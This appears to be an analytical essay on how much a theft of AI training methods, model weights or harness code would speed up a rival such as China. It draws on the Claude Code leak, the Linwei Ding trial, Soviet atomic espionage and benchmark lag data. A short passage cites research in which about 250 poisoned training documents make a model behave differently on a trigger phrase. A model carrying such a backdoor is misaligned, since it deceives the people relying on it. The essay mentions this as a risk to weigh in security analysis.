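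The estimate depends heavily on the slope. Slopes from the first two Llama families give 5× and 4× a year, while the slope from Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the full range runs from 1× to 50×. When Ho and colleagues looked only at the models with the most efficient methods of their time, rather than the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to 9×. Anson Ho, the lead author, has since put his best guess at around 10×, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×, but he warns that this guess could easily change.

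*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) gives the highest recent estimate, finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. The estimate covers developers repeating what someone else has already done, so it is relevant to a country trying to catch up. But these later models can need less compute because their developers trained them on the outputs of larger models, which does not help anyone build the first model at a new level.

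The table repeats the calculation with these estimates. The rival still has a tenth of the compute and uses year-old methods, and compute still grows 5× a year.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Gap before the theft | Lag before (months) | Lag after (months) | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 30× | 15.1 | 10.2 | 4.9 |
| 6× | 60× | 14.4 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| 9× | 90× | 14.2 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| 16× | 160× | 13.9 | 6.3 | 7.6 |

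Faster progress in methods hardly changes the rival's lag before the theft. It leaves the rival further behind in effective compute, but the leader also takes less time to make any given gain. But chips matter less when methods improve faster. If methods improve 9× a year, a tenfold shortage of compute sets the rival back only about seven months, and theft removes nearly half of the total lag.

If progress is 60× a year, the top of MIRI's range, the theft saves less than nine months. It could never save more than twelve, because stolen secrets can't save more time than the age of the methods they replace. If progress is 2× a year, the bottom of Ho's interval, the theft saves under four months. The saving therefore ranges only from four to nine months, even though the estimates of progress differ by a factor of thirty.

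### Methods that work better with more compute

Epoch AI, writing about Chinese and open-weight developers, argues that copying methods narrows a compute gap only if it helps the side with less compute much more than the side with more. If both sides adopt the same improvement, a tenfold gap remains tenfold. Epoch doubts that copying favors the side with less compute enough to narrow the gap, because researchers move in both directions and the large American labs read what Chinese ones publish.

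This argument is weaker against theft than against ordinary copying, because a thief gains methods the victim already has and gives nothing back. But the thief is still limited to its own chips, and the benefit may be smaller than it looks if some methods work best at large scale.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that some training techniques save a greater proportion of compute in larger runs. They trained small models with different combinations of old and new techniques and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same accuracy. Most techniques added since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of 10. By contrast, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models, cut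 the compute needed by a factor of about 6 in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend held, a developer with ten times the compute would gain about 2.6 times as much efficiency from the switch.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in methods has favoured developers with more compute. But their largest runs used about 10¹⁸ operations, and they extrapolated to 10²³, a hundred thousand times more. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation heroic, though it finds the result plausible.

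In the worked example, suppose a year's worth of new methods triples the leader's efficiency but only doubles that of a rival with a tenth of the compute. Stealing them all would narrow the gap from 30-fold to 15-fold and cut the lag from 15 months to 12, saving three months instead of five.

The stolen methods may also overlap with the thief's own. Gundlach and colleagues got a total gain of 7.9× when they combined the improvements they had tested, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7×.

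This may not apply to today's secrets. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains they could explain to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both are public, so no state needs to steal them. Few people outside the labs can know whether the methods developers now keep secret also depend on scale.

A stolen method can also be more valuable if it took large experiments to develop. A team from the University of Chicago, writing for Epoch AI, found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small experiments and fail in large ones. A rival with few chips cannot run many large experiments, so it would benefit greatly from a list of which ideas had worked at full scale and which had not.

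The worked example leaves out this benefit, which could be as large as the rest. Suppose the rival spent a quarter of its research and training compute on final training runs and three quarters on experiments. If the stolen results let it skip enough experiments to double the compute for final runs, the gap after the theft would be 5 instead of 10. The lag would fall to about seven months, and the theft would have saved the rival eight months.

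It is not clear that a thief could skip so many experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu can already learn a good deal from published papers and industry gossip, and Epoch AI points out that they have still had to pay for experiments. But a lab's internal records also cover failures, which papers and gossip rarely do.

### How much of the frontier comes from compute

These calculations treat methods and compute as two separate advantages. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), MIT researchers Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson tried to measure how much each contributes in practice. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them open-weight models from a public leaderboard. For each model, they had an estimate of training compute and a score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

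One study used a regression to predict a model's score from its training compute, release period and developer. The release period captures improvements shared across the field, and the developer captures the "secret sauce", meaning anything that makes one company consistently more efficient than others. The study attributed the remaining variation to the individual model.

In the regression, the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 0.79 for every tenfold increase in compute. At equal compute, and allowing for differences between developers, the log-odds were 0.69 higher for models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) than for those from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). Multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, would produce the same gain. The periods are a little over a year and a half apart on average, so improvements in shared methods were equivalent to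 multiplying compute by slightly more than 3 each year, in line with the older estimate.

Mertens and colleagues then used a Shapley decomposition to divide the variation in scores among the factors. This method adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and credits each with the average share of variation it adds to the explanation. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 percent of the variation and shared progress only a few percent. The developer explained between 14 and 34 percent, depending on which models they included. Almost half of the variation in the full sample was specific to individual models.

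The study's headline finding, that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, comes from a different calculation. It divides the predicted score of each period's top-scoring model among the factors that contributed to it. Compute's share was 77 percent for Llama 2 70B, the leader in the first period, and 88 percent for GPT-4.5, the leader in the last.

Comparing these two models shows why. GPT-4.5 used an estimated 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's model, which should have raised its log-odds by 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI's methods and Meta's added just 0.3. These sum to 3.9, but the actual increase was 2.5, because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for an OpenAI model of its size.

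Methods mattered much more for smaller models. The most efficient developer in the data needed up to 61 times less compute than others to reach the same score. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a low fixed score fell by a factor of 50 over the period, and company techniques contributed about as much to this as shared progress. A state with little compute could therefore use stolen methods to build cheap, fairly capable models, though not to reach the frontier, and for many purposes it could download an existing model instead.

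This is useful evidence that secrets alone do not make a frontier developer, but weaker evidence of what stealing from today's leading labs is worth. The company effects for those labs are the hardest to measure, because the data include few models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The estimates for all three are too imprecise to distinguish from those for small developers. The training compute figures for large closed models are guesses from a single website, although compute remained dominant at the frontier when Mertens and colleagues left those models out. The company effect also includes the benefits of proprietary data and good engineering, as well as techniques that someone could steal.

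The main results rest on one benchmark, but a check on a set of hard mathematics problems gave similar results, with a somewhat larger role for company methods. The data stop in March 2025, which is a long time ago in this field.

The most serious omission is reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate work before they answer. Mertens and colleagues left them out because they could not count the compute such models use while reasoning. When they included the ten reasoning models they had found, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor.

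Reasoning was probably the most valuable new method of the period. Ho and colleagues rank o1-mini and o3-mini, two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, above the enormous GPT-4.5. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained roughly 10× in efficiency on science and mathematics benchmarks. At 15× growth a year, a tenfold gain equals about ten months of growth. A state that stole the method before anyone else knew of it could have gained twice as much as from a year of ordinary improvements, at least on tasks of that kind. How long it kept the gain would have depended on how quickly others worked out the method, and several labs had their own reasoning models within months.

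### The Claude Code leak

Anthropic accidentally made some of its know-how public when it leaked the source code of Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude models read, write and run code on a user's computer. On 31 March 2026, a security researcher, Chaofan Shou, noticed that version 2.1.88 included a file from which anyone could reconstruct the original source code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). Copies spread within hours across GitHub, a site for sharing code. The leak contained nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Anthropic blamed human error and said that nobody had breached its security.

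Users had made more than 40,000 copies before Anthropic withdrew the release, according to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic also sent copyright notices against over 8,000 copies and adaptations. Developers in China, where Anthropic does not offer its services, rushed to download the code and study how the tool manages its memory and organises its work, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Claw Times. One Beijing software architect called the code a treasure.

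The leaked code was a harness, the software that gives a model tools, controls what the model sees, and prompts the user for permission before risky steps. The leak did not include model weights, and the code was not a training method. RAND counts harnesses among inference insights, which are the cheapest to adopt because they need no training run.

Rivals learned something about Anthropic's plans. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) lists features that appeared finished but had not been released, such as an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is idle. It presents this roadmap as the main news, because outside developers had already reverse-engineered Claude Code.

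It is much harder to show that any rival's product improved. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. It compares the source code of eleven such tools, including the leaked copy of Claude Code. The researchers had already examined eight of them in April, so they could see what had changed by July. OpenAI's Codex had adopted Claude Code's names for hooks, which are points where users can attach their own commands, and could import Claude Code's sessions and settings. OpenHands, an open-source tool, could read Claude Code's plugin format.

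These changes make it easier for customers to switch from Claude Code, but they are weak evidence that competitors benefited from the leak. Hooks and plugins are made for outsiders to use, so a competitor could have copied them without the leak. Barbaste and colleagues do not attribute the imitation to the leak, and they did not measure whether it improved any tool's performance.

The code may also have been worth less than its size suggests. The smallest tool in the study has about 100 lines and reports results on a standard coding benchmark in the same range as tools a thousand times larger. Those results are self-reported and come from different models, but they suggest that performance depends mostly on the model. Most of the extra code in a large harness handles safety, cost control and recovery from errors. Rivals could also find good examples of such code elsewhere. Alibaba's Qwen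 Code, for instance, started as a copy of Google's Gemini CLI, according to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026).

Harnesses still have some value, however. Barbaste and colleagues cite a system that automatically improved a very simple harness until it solved 71.9 percent of the problems on that benchmark. The gains carried over to other model families, so a stolen harness could in principle help a rival whose models are quite different.

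Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what any rival gained from the leak. Even a good one would be little help in judging the theft of training methods, which might be worth far more than the leaked code and take months to show up in a new model. The leak also gave the same code to every competitor at once, including American ones, whereas a spy would have given it to one government without Anthropic knowing.

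## Skills and know-how that do not travel with files

The estimates of what stolen training methods are worth assume that the thief can use them, which may be too generous. Engineers with full plans for a complex machine sometimes can't build it, or need years of their own trial and error to do so.

### Why plans may not be enough

Part of the difficulty is tacit knowledge, skill that people gain from practice and never fully write down. An experienced engineer may know which of ten possible faults to check first without being able to explain why. Newcomers mostly learn such skills by working beside someone who has them.

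For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed weapons designers and traced how the bomb spread from one country to the next. The designers relied heavily on judgement that had taken them years to acquire, for example about whether a small change to a tested design would matter. British scientists had worked on the wartime American bomb, yet Britain took more than five years to get from its decision to build one in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952, longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also had far less money, so missing skill explains only part of the delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if the last designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a sense be uninvented, because anyone who wanted them again would have to redo much of the work,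 even with the documents in hand.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying a rival's weapons is harder than it was a century ago, although many scholars of international politics assume that latecomers can easily copy what the leader spent years developing. Before the First World War, Germany could match Britain's new *Dreadnought* type of battleship fairly quickly because it already had the necessary shipyards, steelworks and engineers. China has had much more trouble matching American stealth fighters, even though Chinese hackers reportedly stole a lot of design data. A modern fighter has so many interacting parts that a small departure from the original can spoil its performance, and its engines need materials and manufacturing skills that few companies have.

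China has put many more of its own stealth fighters into service since then, so the obstacle looks more like a long delay than a permanent barrier. But a frontier model is out of date within a year, so a delay that an air force can tolerate would make most AI theft pointless.

The organisation that receives the plans also needs someone who can understand them, notice what is missing and persuade the people in charge to act. Even a state with excellent scientists can fail at the last step, as the Soviet Union did for part of the Second World War.

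### What the Soviet Union gained from its spies

An atomic bomb needs a core of uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 is a tiny fraction of natural uranium and very hard to separate, whereas a reactor can make plutonium from ordinary uranium. The simplest bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another. That design does not work with plutonium, which needs a more difficult one called implosion, in which explosives squeeze the core from all sides.

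According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws on the main histories of the period, spies in the Manhattan Project (the wartime American bomb programme) passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to Moscow. The Soviets received the implosion design from two people separately and copied it for their first bomb. They also obtained methods for separating uranium, plans of the American plant at Oak Ridge, data on a Canadian reactor, and a few physical samples.

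The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. The historian David Holloway, whom the essay quotes, thinks it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American design. By that estimate, spying saved two to three years, cutting the Soviet lag from six or seven years to four. Holloway adds that spying would have saved more time if Soviet leaders had paid closer attention to the material during the war.

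Another historian, Michael Gordin, is not sure that espionage saved the Soviets any time. They checked and rechecked everything the spies sent, partly because it might have been American disinformation and partly because the project's leaders had reason to expect execution if the first test failed. Gordin considers it an open question whether all this checking took less work than starting from scratch, though he concedes that the Soviets "surely saved much uncertainty". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* agrees with Holloway, because checking a design is normally easier than coming up with one. That seems right, although the essay also says that Holloway's estimate of two to three years is probably a subjective guess.

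A separate argument is that uranium and industry limited how fast the Soviet Union could build a bomb, whatever its spies sent. Most of the Manhattan Project's effort went into producing material for the core, and the Soviet Union had to do the same with poor ore, because the Western allies had tried to corner the world's good ore. A country can work on the design and the material at the same time, but it needs both to have a bomb. Suppose Soviet reactors could not have produced enough plutonium before 1949. If Soviet physicists would have finished their own design in 1948, stealing the American one saved no time. If they would have finished in 1951, stealing it saved two years, and getting it earlier would not have saved more.

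This is a good reason to doubt that the 10,000 pages saved the Soviets more than a few years, but it does not show that they were useless. The stolen papers also helped with getting material for the bomb. Low-grade ore was good enough for making plutonium, while separating enough uranium-235 from it would have been slower and more expensive. The stolen design worked with plutonium, so the Soviets could take the route that suited the ore they had. Without the spies, the Western attempt to corner the ore might have delayed them much longer.

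Some of the saving came from a public document rather than from spies. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project. According to Gordin, the Soviets used it as a checklist of problems to solve and as a primer for the thousands of engineers and workers they drafted into the programme. Nobody can say how much of the saving came from the report and how much from the stolen papers.

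Holloway thinks the Soviets could make good use of the intelligence because their own science was advanced. They had strong schools of physics and radiochemistry and competent engineers, and their physicists had made real progress on chain reactions before the war. A country without such scientists and engineers would have got much less from the same 10,000 pages.

The Soviet case weakens the argument that a rival able to exploit a theft has little need of it. The Soviet Union would have built a bomb within a few years without espionage, but getting one sooner still mattered. In 1948 Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared that the Americans would intervene. In 1950 he agreed, in part because he now had a bomb that he thought would deter them. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that without espionage the Korean War would quite possibly have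 started later or not at all.

But theft could save the Soviets two or three years only because they were so far behind. China's lag in AI is short enough that an equally successful theft would directly save it only months.

### Weights and recipes compared with a bomb design

After the Soviets received the implosion design, they had to check it, obtain the fissile material, build the plants, train the workers, and then assemble and test a bomb. Someone who steals a model's weights can skip most of these steps.

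Once the model runs, the thief can question it and know within hours whether it is as good as the original. A few hours of questions would not rule out hidden sabotage, however, a worry that resembles the Soviet fear of disinformation. Lohn mentions American research in which as few as 250 documents in the training data were enough to make a model behave differently when it meets a certain phrase. He raises this to explain why Beijing distrusts foreign AI, but a general who wanted to rely on a stolen model would have the same worry.

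A copy of a weight file is identical to the original, so a thief can use it without any of the considerable skill the developer's staff needed to produce it. Someone who steals the drawing of a turbine blade, by contrast, still needs a factory and people who know how to run it. The thief of a model does have to supply chips, although one copy of a large model needs only a server or two. Getting the model to run well also takes some engineering, which engineers in many countries already practise on open-weight models.

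Unlike the lithography machine that Lohn describes, which needs experienced engineers to keep it running, a stolen model does not wear out. It will give answers of the same quality next year, although better models will exist by then. The lack of know-how becomes a problem when the thief wants to build the next model.

A stolen training recipe is much more like the bomb design. The thief has to train models to check it, which takes chips and time. The thief then has to collect suitable data and get thousands of chips to work together for weeks while some of them break down. If the model stops improving halfway through, engineers have to work out whether the cause is the data, the software, a faulty chip or the recipe itself. The thief's engineers may lack the developer's experience with such failures. Gwern Branwen, a writer who thinks AI progress mostly requires making models bigger, still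 warns anyone copying such an effort to "never underestimate the amount of tweaking and special sauce it takes".

A stolen training recipe is in some ways easier to use than a blueprint, though. Part of it is computer code, which runs as delivered if the thief has similar hardware and the other software it depends on. Experiments are also easier to repeat than they were for the Soviets, who had no plutonium to spare for a failed test. An AI developer can try a stolen method on a small model, see it fail, change something and try again the same day.

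Some methods need very little know-how. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that simple, abstract ideas are the easiest for a spy to pass on, so espionage should matter most if progress in AI depends on a few theoretical breakthroughs. If progress comes mainly from making models larger, such ideas are worth less, and a thief would gain more from details of how the leader handles data and assembles its computing power. Such detail takes many pages to convey, but the 10,000 pages from the Manhattan Project included a lot of it.

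A spy can hardly copy the ability to choose what to work on next, which researchers call taste. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has described how doctoral students acquire it partly by watching how their supervisor reacts to each idea they propose. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, reported that at Berkeley advanced students had much better taste than beginners, and professors had better taste than advanced students. Nobody seems to know whether researchers at the best lab have much better taste than those at the second-best. If they do, a rival that steals all their methods will match them for a while and then fall behind again, because its own researchers will choose worse projects.

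### What became of Linwei Ding's 14,000 pages

Linwei Ding's case is the closest thing to a test of whether stolen AI documents are enough on their own. Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that by his trial the government counted 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages. Prosecutors claimed that 105 of the documents were trade secrets.

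The files that former Google engineer Ding took described the hardware and software on which Google trains and runs its models. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists detailed information about Google's TPU chips, its systems built around graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The files were close to a blueprint, and anyone who wanted to use them would have had to build or adapt a computing system.

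He meant to do roughly that. In June 2022 Rongshu, a young Beijing company, offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing large clusters of AI chips. That November he circulated a company document that mentions experience with Google's ten-thousand-processor platform and adds, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In applying to a Shanghai government talent programme, he wrote that his product would help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. The Department of Justice also cites an internal memo in which Zhisuan planned to sell its services to Chinese government agencies and universities.

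According to The Wire China, a business magazine that covered the trial, Ding and Rongshu's chairman, Yuan Ye, pitched their plan to three prominent investment firms in April 2023, when Ding had been copying files for almost a year. All three declined. One of them, Sinovation Ventures, replied that it saw demand for the product but needed a deeper explanation of how they would implement it.

Ding then left Rongshu and did somewhat better on his own. Zhisuan hired two full-time employees and one part-time one, and was accepted by MiraclePlus, a well-known start-up programme in Beijing. According to the indictment, Ding signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7 percent of Zhisuan in return for capital, although MiraclePlus now denies having invested (The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*). Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai,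 offered 10 million yuan if the head of MiraclePlus took part. Ding's application to MiraclePlus included a video demonstrating a product that prosecutors said was Google's own technology.

The FBI searched Ding's home and seized his devices on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. There seems to be no public evidence that Zhisuan ever had a working system. The indictment calls it a company that "proposed to develop" one. An October 2026 Bloomberg story in The Straits Times says Zhisuan did develop a platform for training AI models, but describes no finished product or customers. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them.

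Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, told the jury that he found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. A defence witness could be expected to say this, and his assessment leaves out the other 1,150 documents and what Ding knew after four years of working on the system. Still, the prosecution had every reason to show the jury a working copy if one existed.

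The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August. He found that Ding had at most developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", and only after the uploads (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Chhabria wrote that the trial evidence portrayed the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Atkins, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, 2026). In September he sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*).

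The government is still pursuing the larger claim. The Justice Department is appealing, and in October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related companies, as Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports. The State Department says that Zhisuan "engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft of trade secrets, which could describe a company that took part in a theft but gained nothing from it.

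Such documents may still be useful. Ding had a tiny company, no large cluster of his own and only a few months before the FBI arrived, so he never had a real chance to use them. A state laboratory with ten thousand chips and a hundred engineers might have learned a good deal from the same 14,000 pages.

The case is better evidence of what Chinese companies thought they needed, which was mostly a person. Rongshu offered Ding a salary, and in August 2022 Yuan asked him to tell the company's software team about an internal Google library. Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that the knowledge no longer was once someone had left the job. However, a recruiter who had introduced Ding to several Chinese companies relayed feedback from one of them that Google builds most of its infrastructure itself and integrates it so tightly that its engineers may struggle to adapt elsewhere.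 If so, their notes are probably even harder to use at another company.

### How much missing know-how holds China back today

China is much better placed to absorb stolen methods than a start-up with three employees. The best evidence is what DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have already built despite a shortage of chips. Engineers who can do that can surely read an American training recipe, see what is new in it and test it. They resemble the Soviet physicists in Holloway's account, who understood the stolen papers because they had already done much of the work. According to the Associated Press, China's commerce ministry insists that the country's AI achievements have nothing to do with stolen secrets. The ministry would say this whether or not it were true, and being good at AI research does not rule out theft.

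If China lacks know-how anywhere, it is probably in running the very largest clusters, because its developers have had fewer chips to practise on. Ding claimed on one of his slides that fewer than ten people in the world could build a platform of tens of thousands of AI processors, and that he was one of them. He was a mid-level engineer boasting in a sales pitch, but he evidently expected a Chinese audience in 2023 to think the skill was rare. It has surely become less rare since then. A lasting shortage of chips would still leave Chinese engineers with less experience of the biggest training runs than American engineers, and stolen documents would not fully make up for that.

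The obvious way to get tacit knowledge is to hire people who have it. Lohn told the congressional commission that China has used rewards, such as the Thousand Talents Program, and coercion to bring AI researchers to the country. He thinks American policies that discourage foreign researchers have helped China do this. The United States made the same mistake during the Cold War, when it deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, on unproven allegations of spying. He went on to build missile systems for China.

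Recruiting former spies for their know-how works less well than hiring engineers openly. The Soviet Union brought home at least two of its agents from the Manhattan Project, George Koval and Oscar Seborer, but *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that a lack of trust limited their usefulness. An engineer who openly changes jobs doesn't face that distrust, and may break no law if the files stay behind.

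The protection that tacit knowledge gives American companies may be shrinking as they write more of it down for their AI agents. Lohn's most vivid example is the "memory palace", software that stores a verbatim record of every conversation a person has with an AI system, sorted into virtual rooms so the system can find things again. For an engineer at an AI lab, that record might include every failed training run and the discussion of what to try next.

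Lohn gives no estimate of how much know-how companies have recorded in this way, and some of it will always be hard to capture. An engineer who can't explain a hunch to a colleague probably can't explain it to a machine either. But a thief doesn't need the explanation if the records show a thousand problems and what the engineer did about each. Whenever a training run went wrong, the thief's own AI agents could search the records for a similar problem. The Soviets, by contrast, had only a few scientists to go through what the spies sent, and Ding apparently never reopened his files. Such records would also have given Ding a much better answer when investors at Sinovation asked how he would make the system work.

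## How soon rivals reach the same discoveries on their own

Engineers who are skilled enough to use a stolen method may also be skilled enough to discover it themselves. If they would have done so within a few months, the theft gains their country very little. Recent history gives this argument some support. By most estimates, Chinese developers match a leading American model within about four to eight months of its release, although leaks and copying probably account for some of that speed.

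### How much time a theft saves

The argument comes down to a subtraction:

> time saved = time the rival would have needed on its own − absorption time

The time a theft saves a rival is the difference between how long it would have taken to get a working model on its own and how long it takes with the stolen material, both counted from the day of the theft. Suppose training a model with a stolen method takes three months. If the rival would have needed five months to work out the method and train a model with it, the theft saves two months. If it would have needed two years, the theft saves 21 months.

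A secret can also lose its value before the rival would have found it. In the two-year example, if another company published a better method after 12 months, the thief would benefit for only nine months, from month 3 to month 12. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the shelf life of an insight, meaning how long it gives an advantage, ranges from weeks to years.

Stolen weights go out of date quickly at present. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a new model every 51 days on average, down from every 120 days in the period before. If a thief needed two months to get a stolen model working, a newer one would usually be on sale by then, though the stolen model could still be much better than anything else the thief had.

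A rival's current lag is the best guide to how long it would have needed to match stolen weights on its own, because it shows how long the rival usually takes to match a new model. The lag is a poor guide to how long the rival would have needed to discover a single method. It may already know the method and be behind only because it has fewer chips, or it may match the leader's scores by another route. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains most of the performance of frontier models. Cases in which someone copied a particular discovery are better evidence for single methods.

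### Reasoning models and AlphaFold

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months later. Epoch AI reports a rumour, which it finds believable, that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

R1 was not quite as good as o1, however. It scored 12 points lower on a set of tests that Cloutier and colleagues ran, on a scale where the best model of the period scored 100. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview came out. DeepSeek therefore needed four months to get a working version and more than twice as long to match o1. If a thief had stolen the method on the day of release and taken three months to absorb it, the theft would have saved one month in getting a working version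 and five or six in matching o1.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, took longer to copy. A small team of academics released a similar program, RoseTTAFold, seven months after AlphaFold 2. The team knew the outline of DeepMind's design, including the main types of component, but not the exact architecture or training method. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2, according to figures that Epoch AI read off a chart. It needed 64 chips for four weeks, roughly half of AlphaFold 2's computation.

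DeepMind published its full method in July 2021, on the same day that RoseTTAFold came out. A thief who had stolen the method at the start would have had less than seven months to benefit from it, though the full design would probably also have let the thief reach the last ten points of accuracy.

These two cases probably make copying look easier than it usually is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as their example of an insight that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. But a subtle training trick may leave no trace in the finished model. Outsiders who don't know such a trick exists can't tell how long it takes to spread, so the known times are mostly for discoveries that became known outside the company that made them.

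### How far behind Chinese and open-weight models are

The leading American companies stay close to one another. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into a single score, the top position moved among OpenAI, xAI and Google at least six times between April 2025 and April 2026. Some of these changes mean little. In July 2025, for example, xAI took the lead with 147.43 points to OpenAI's 147.27, a difference far smaller than the margin of error.

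Every AI model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since then. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a more elaborate way to measure the lag. CAISI (2026) treats models like students sitting an exam, where each student has an ability and each question a difficulty:

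> chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model in its comparison, in April 2026, it performed about as well as GPT-5, an American model that was then eight months old. CAISI estimated each model's ability from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, accounting for the difficulty of the questions.

The same model looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI works for a government that wants to stay ahead of China, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it included tests that developers could not easily have trained on. In one of these, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 78 percent. The two were only three points apart on a public mathematics test.

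The estimate can vary just as much for a single model. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released the open-weight GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several groups soon compared it with older closed models. CAISI published its comparison in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A third comparison, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), uses an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

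| Who measured GLM-5.2, and on what | Closed model it resembled | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, coding | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 or less |
| yaroslavvb, general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

Z.ai's own claim about GLM-5.2 gives the shortest lag, but CAISI doubts it. On CAISI's unpublished programming test, GLM-5.2 did much worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than both of the models Z.ai named. Long simulated attacks, in which a model must get through a whole network, give the longest lag, but AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such tests. The 3.4-month figure may be too low. The newsletter Interconnects says the Artificial Analysis index may be "a bit unrepresentative of the true frontier".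 It predicts that open models will stay closest in coding, where developers have plenty of public data and can check answers automatically.

### Whether the gap is closing

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open-weight models catch up with closed ones about twice as fast in each generation. They measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model in each of three recent eras. Open models took nearly a year and a half, until July 2024, to match GPT-3.5 Turbo. They took eight and a half months to match o1 and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which the researchers regard as the first model to work reliably as an agent.

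Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and the last figure depends on the choice of model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, and if that figure is used for the third era, the catch-up time fell by less than a third from the second era. Cloutier and colleagues also say they still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for their own work, even though Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests. They point out that developers can raise a model's scores by training it on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks.

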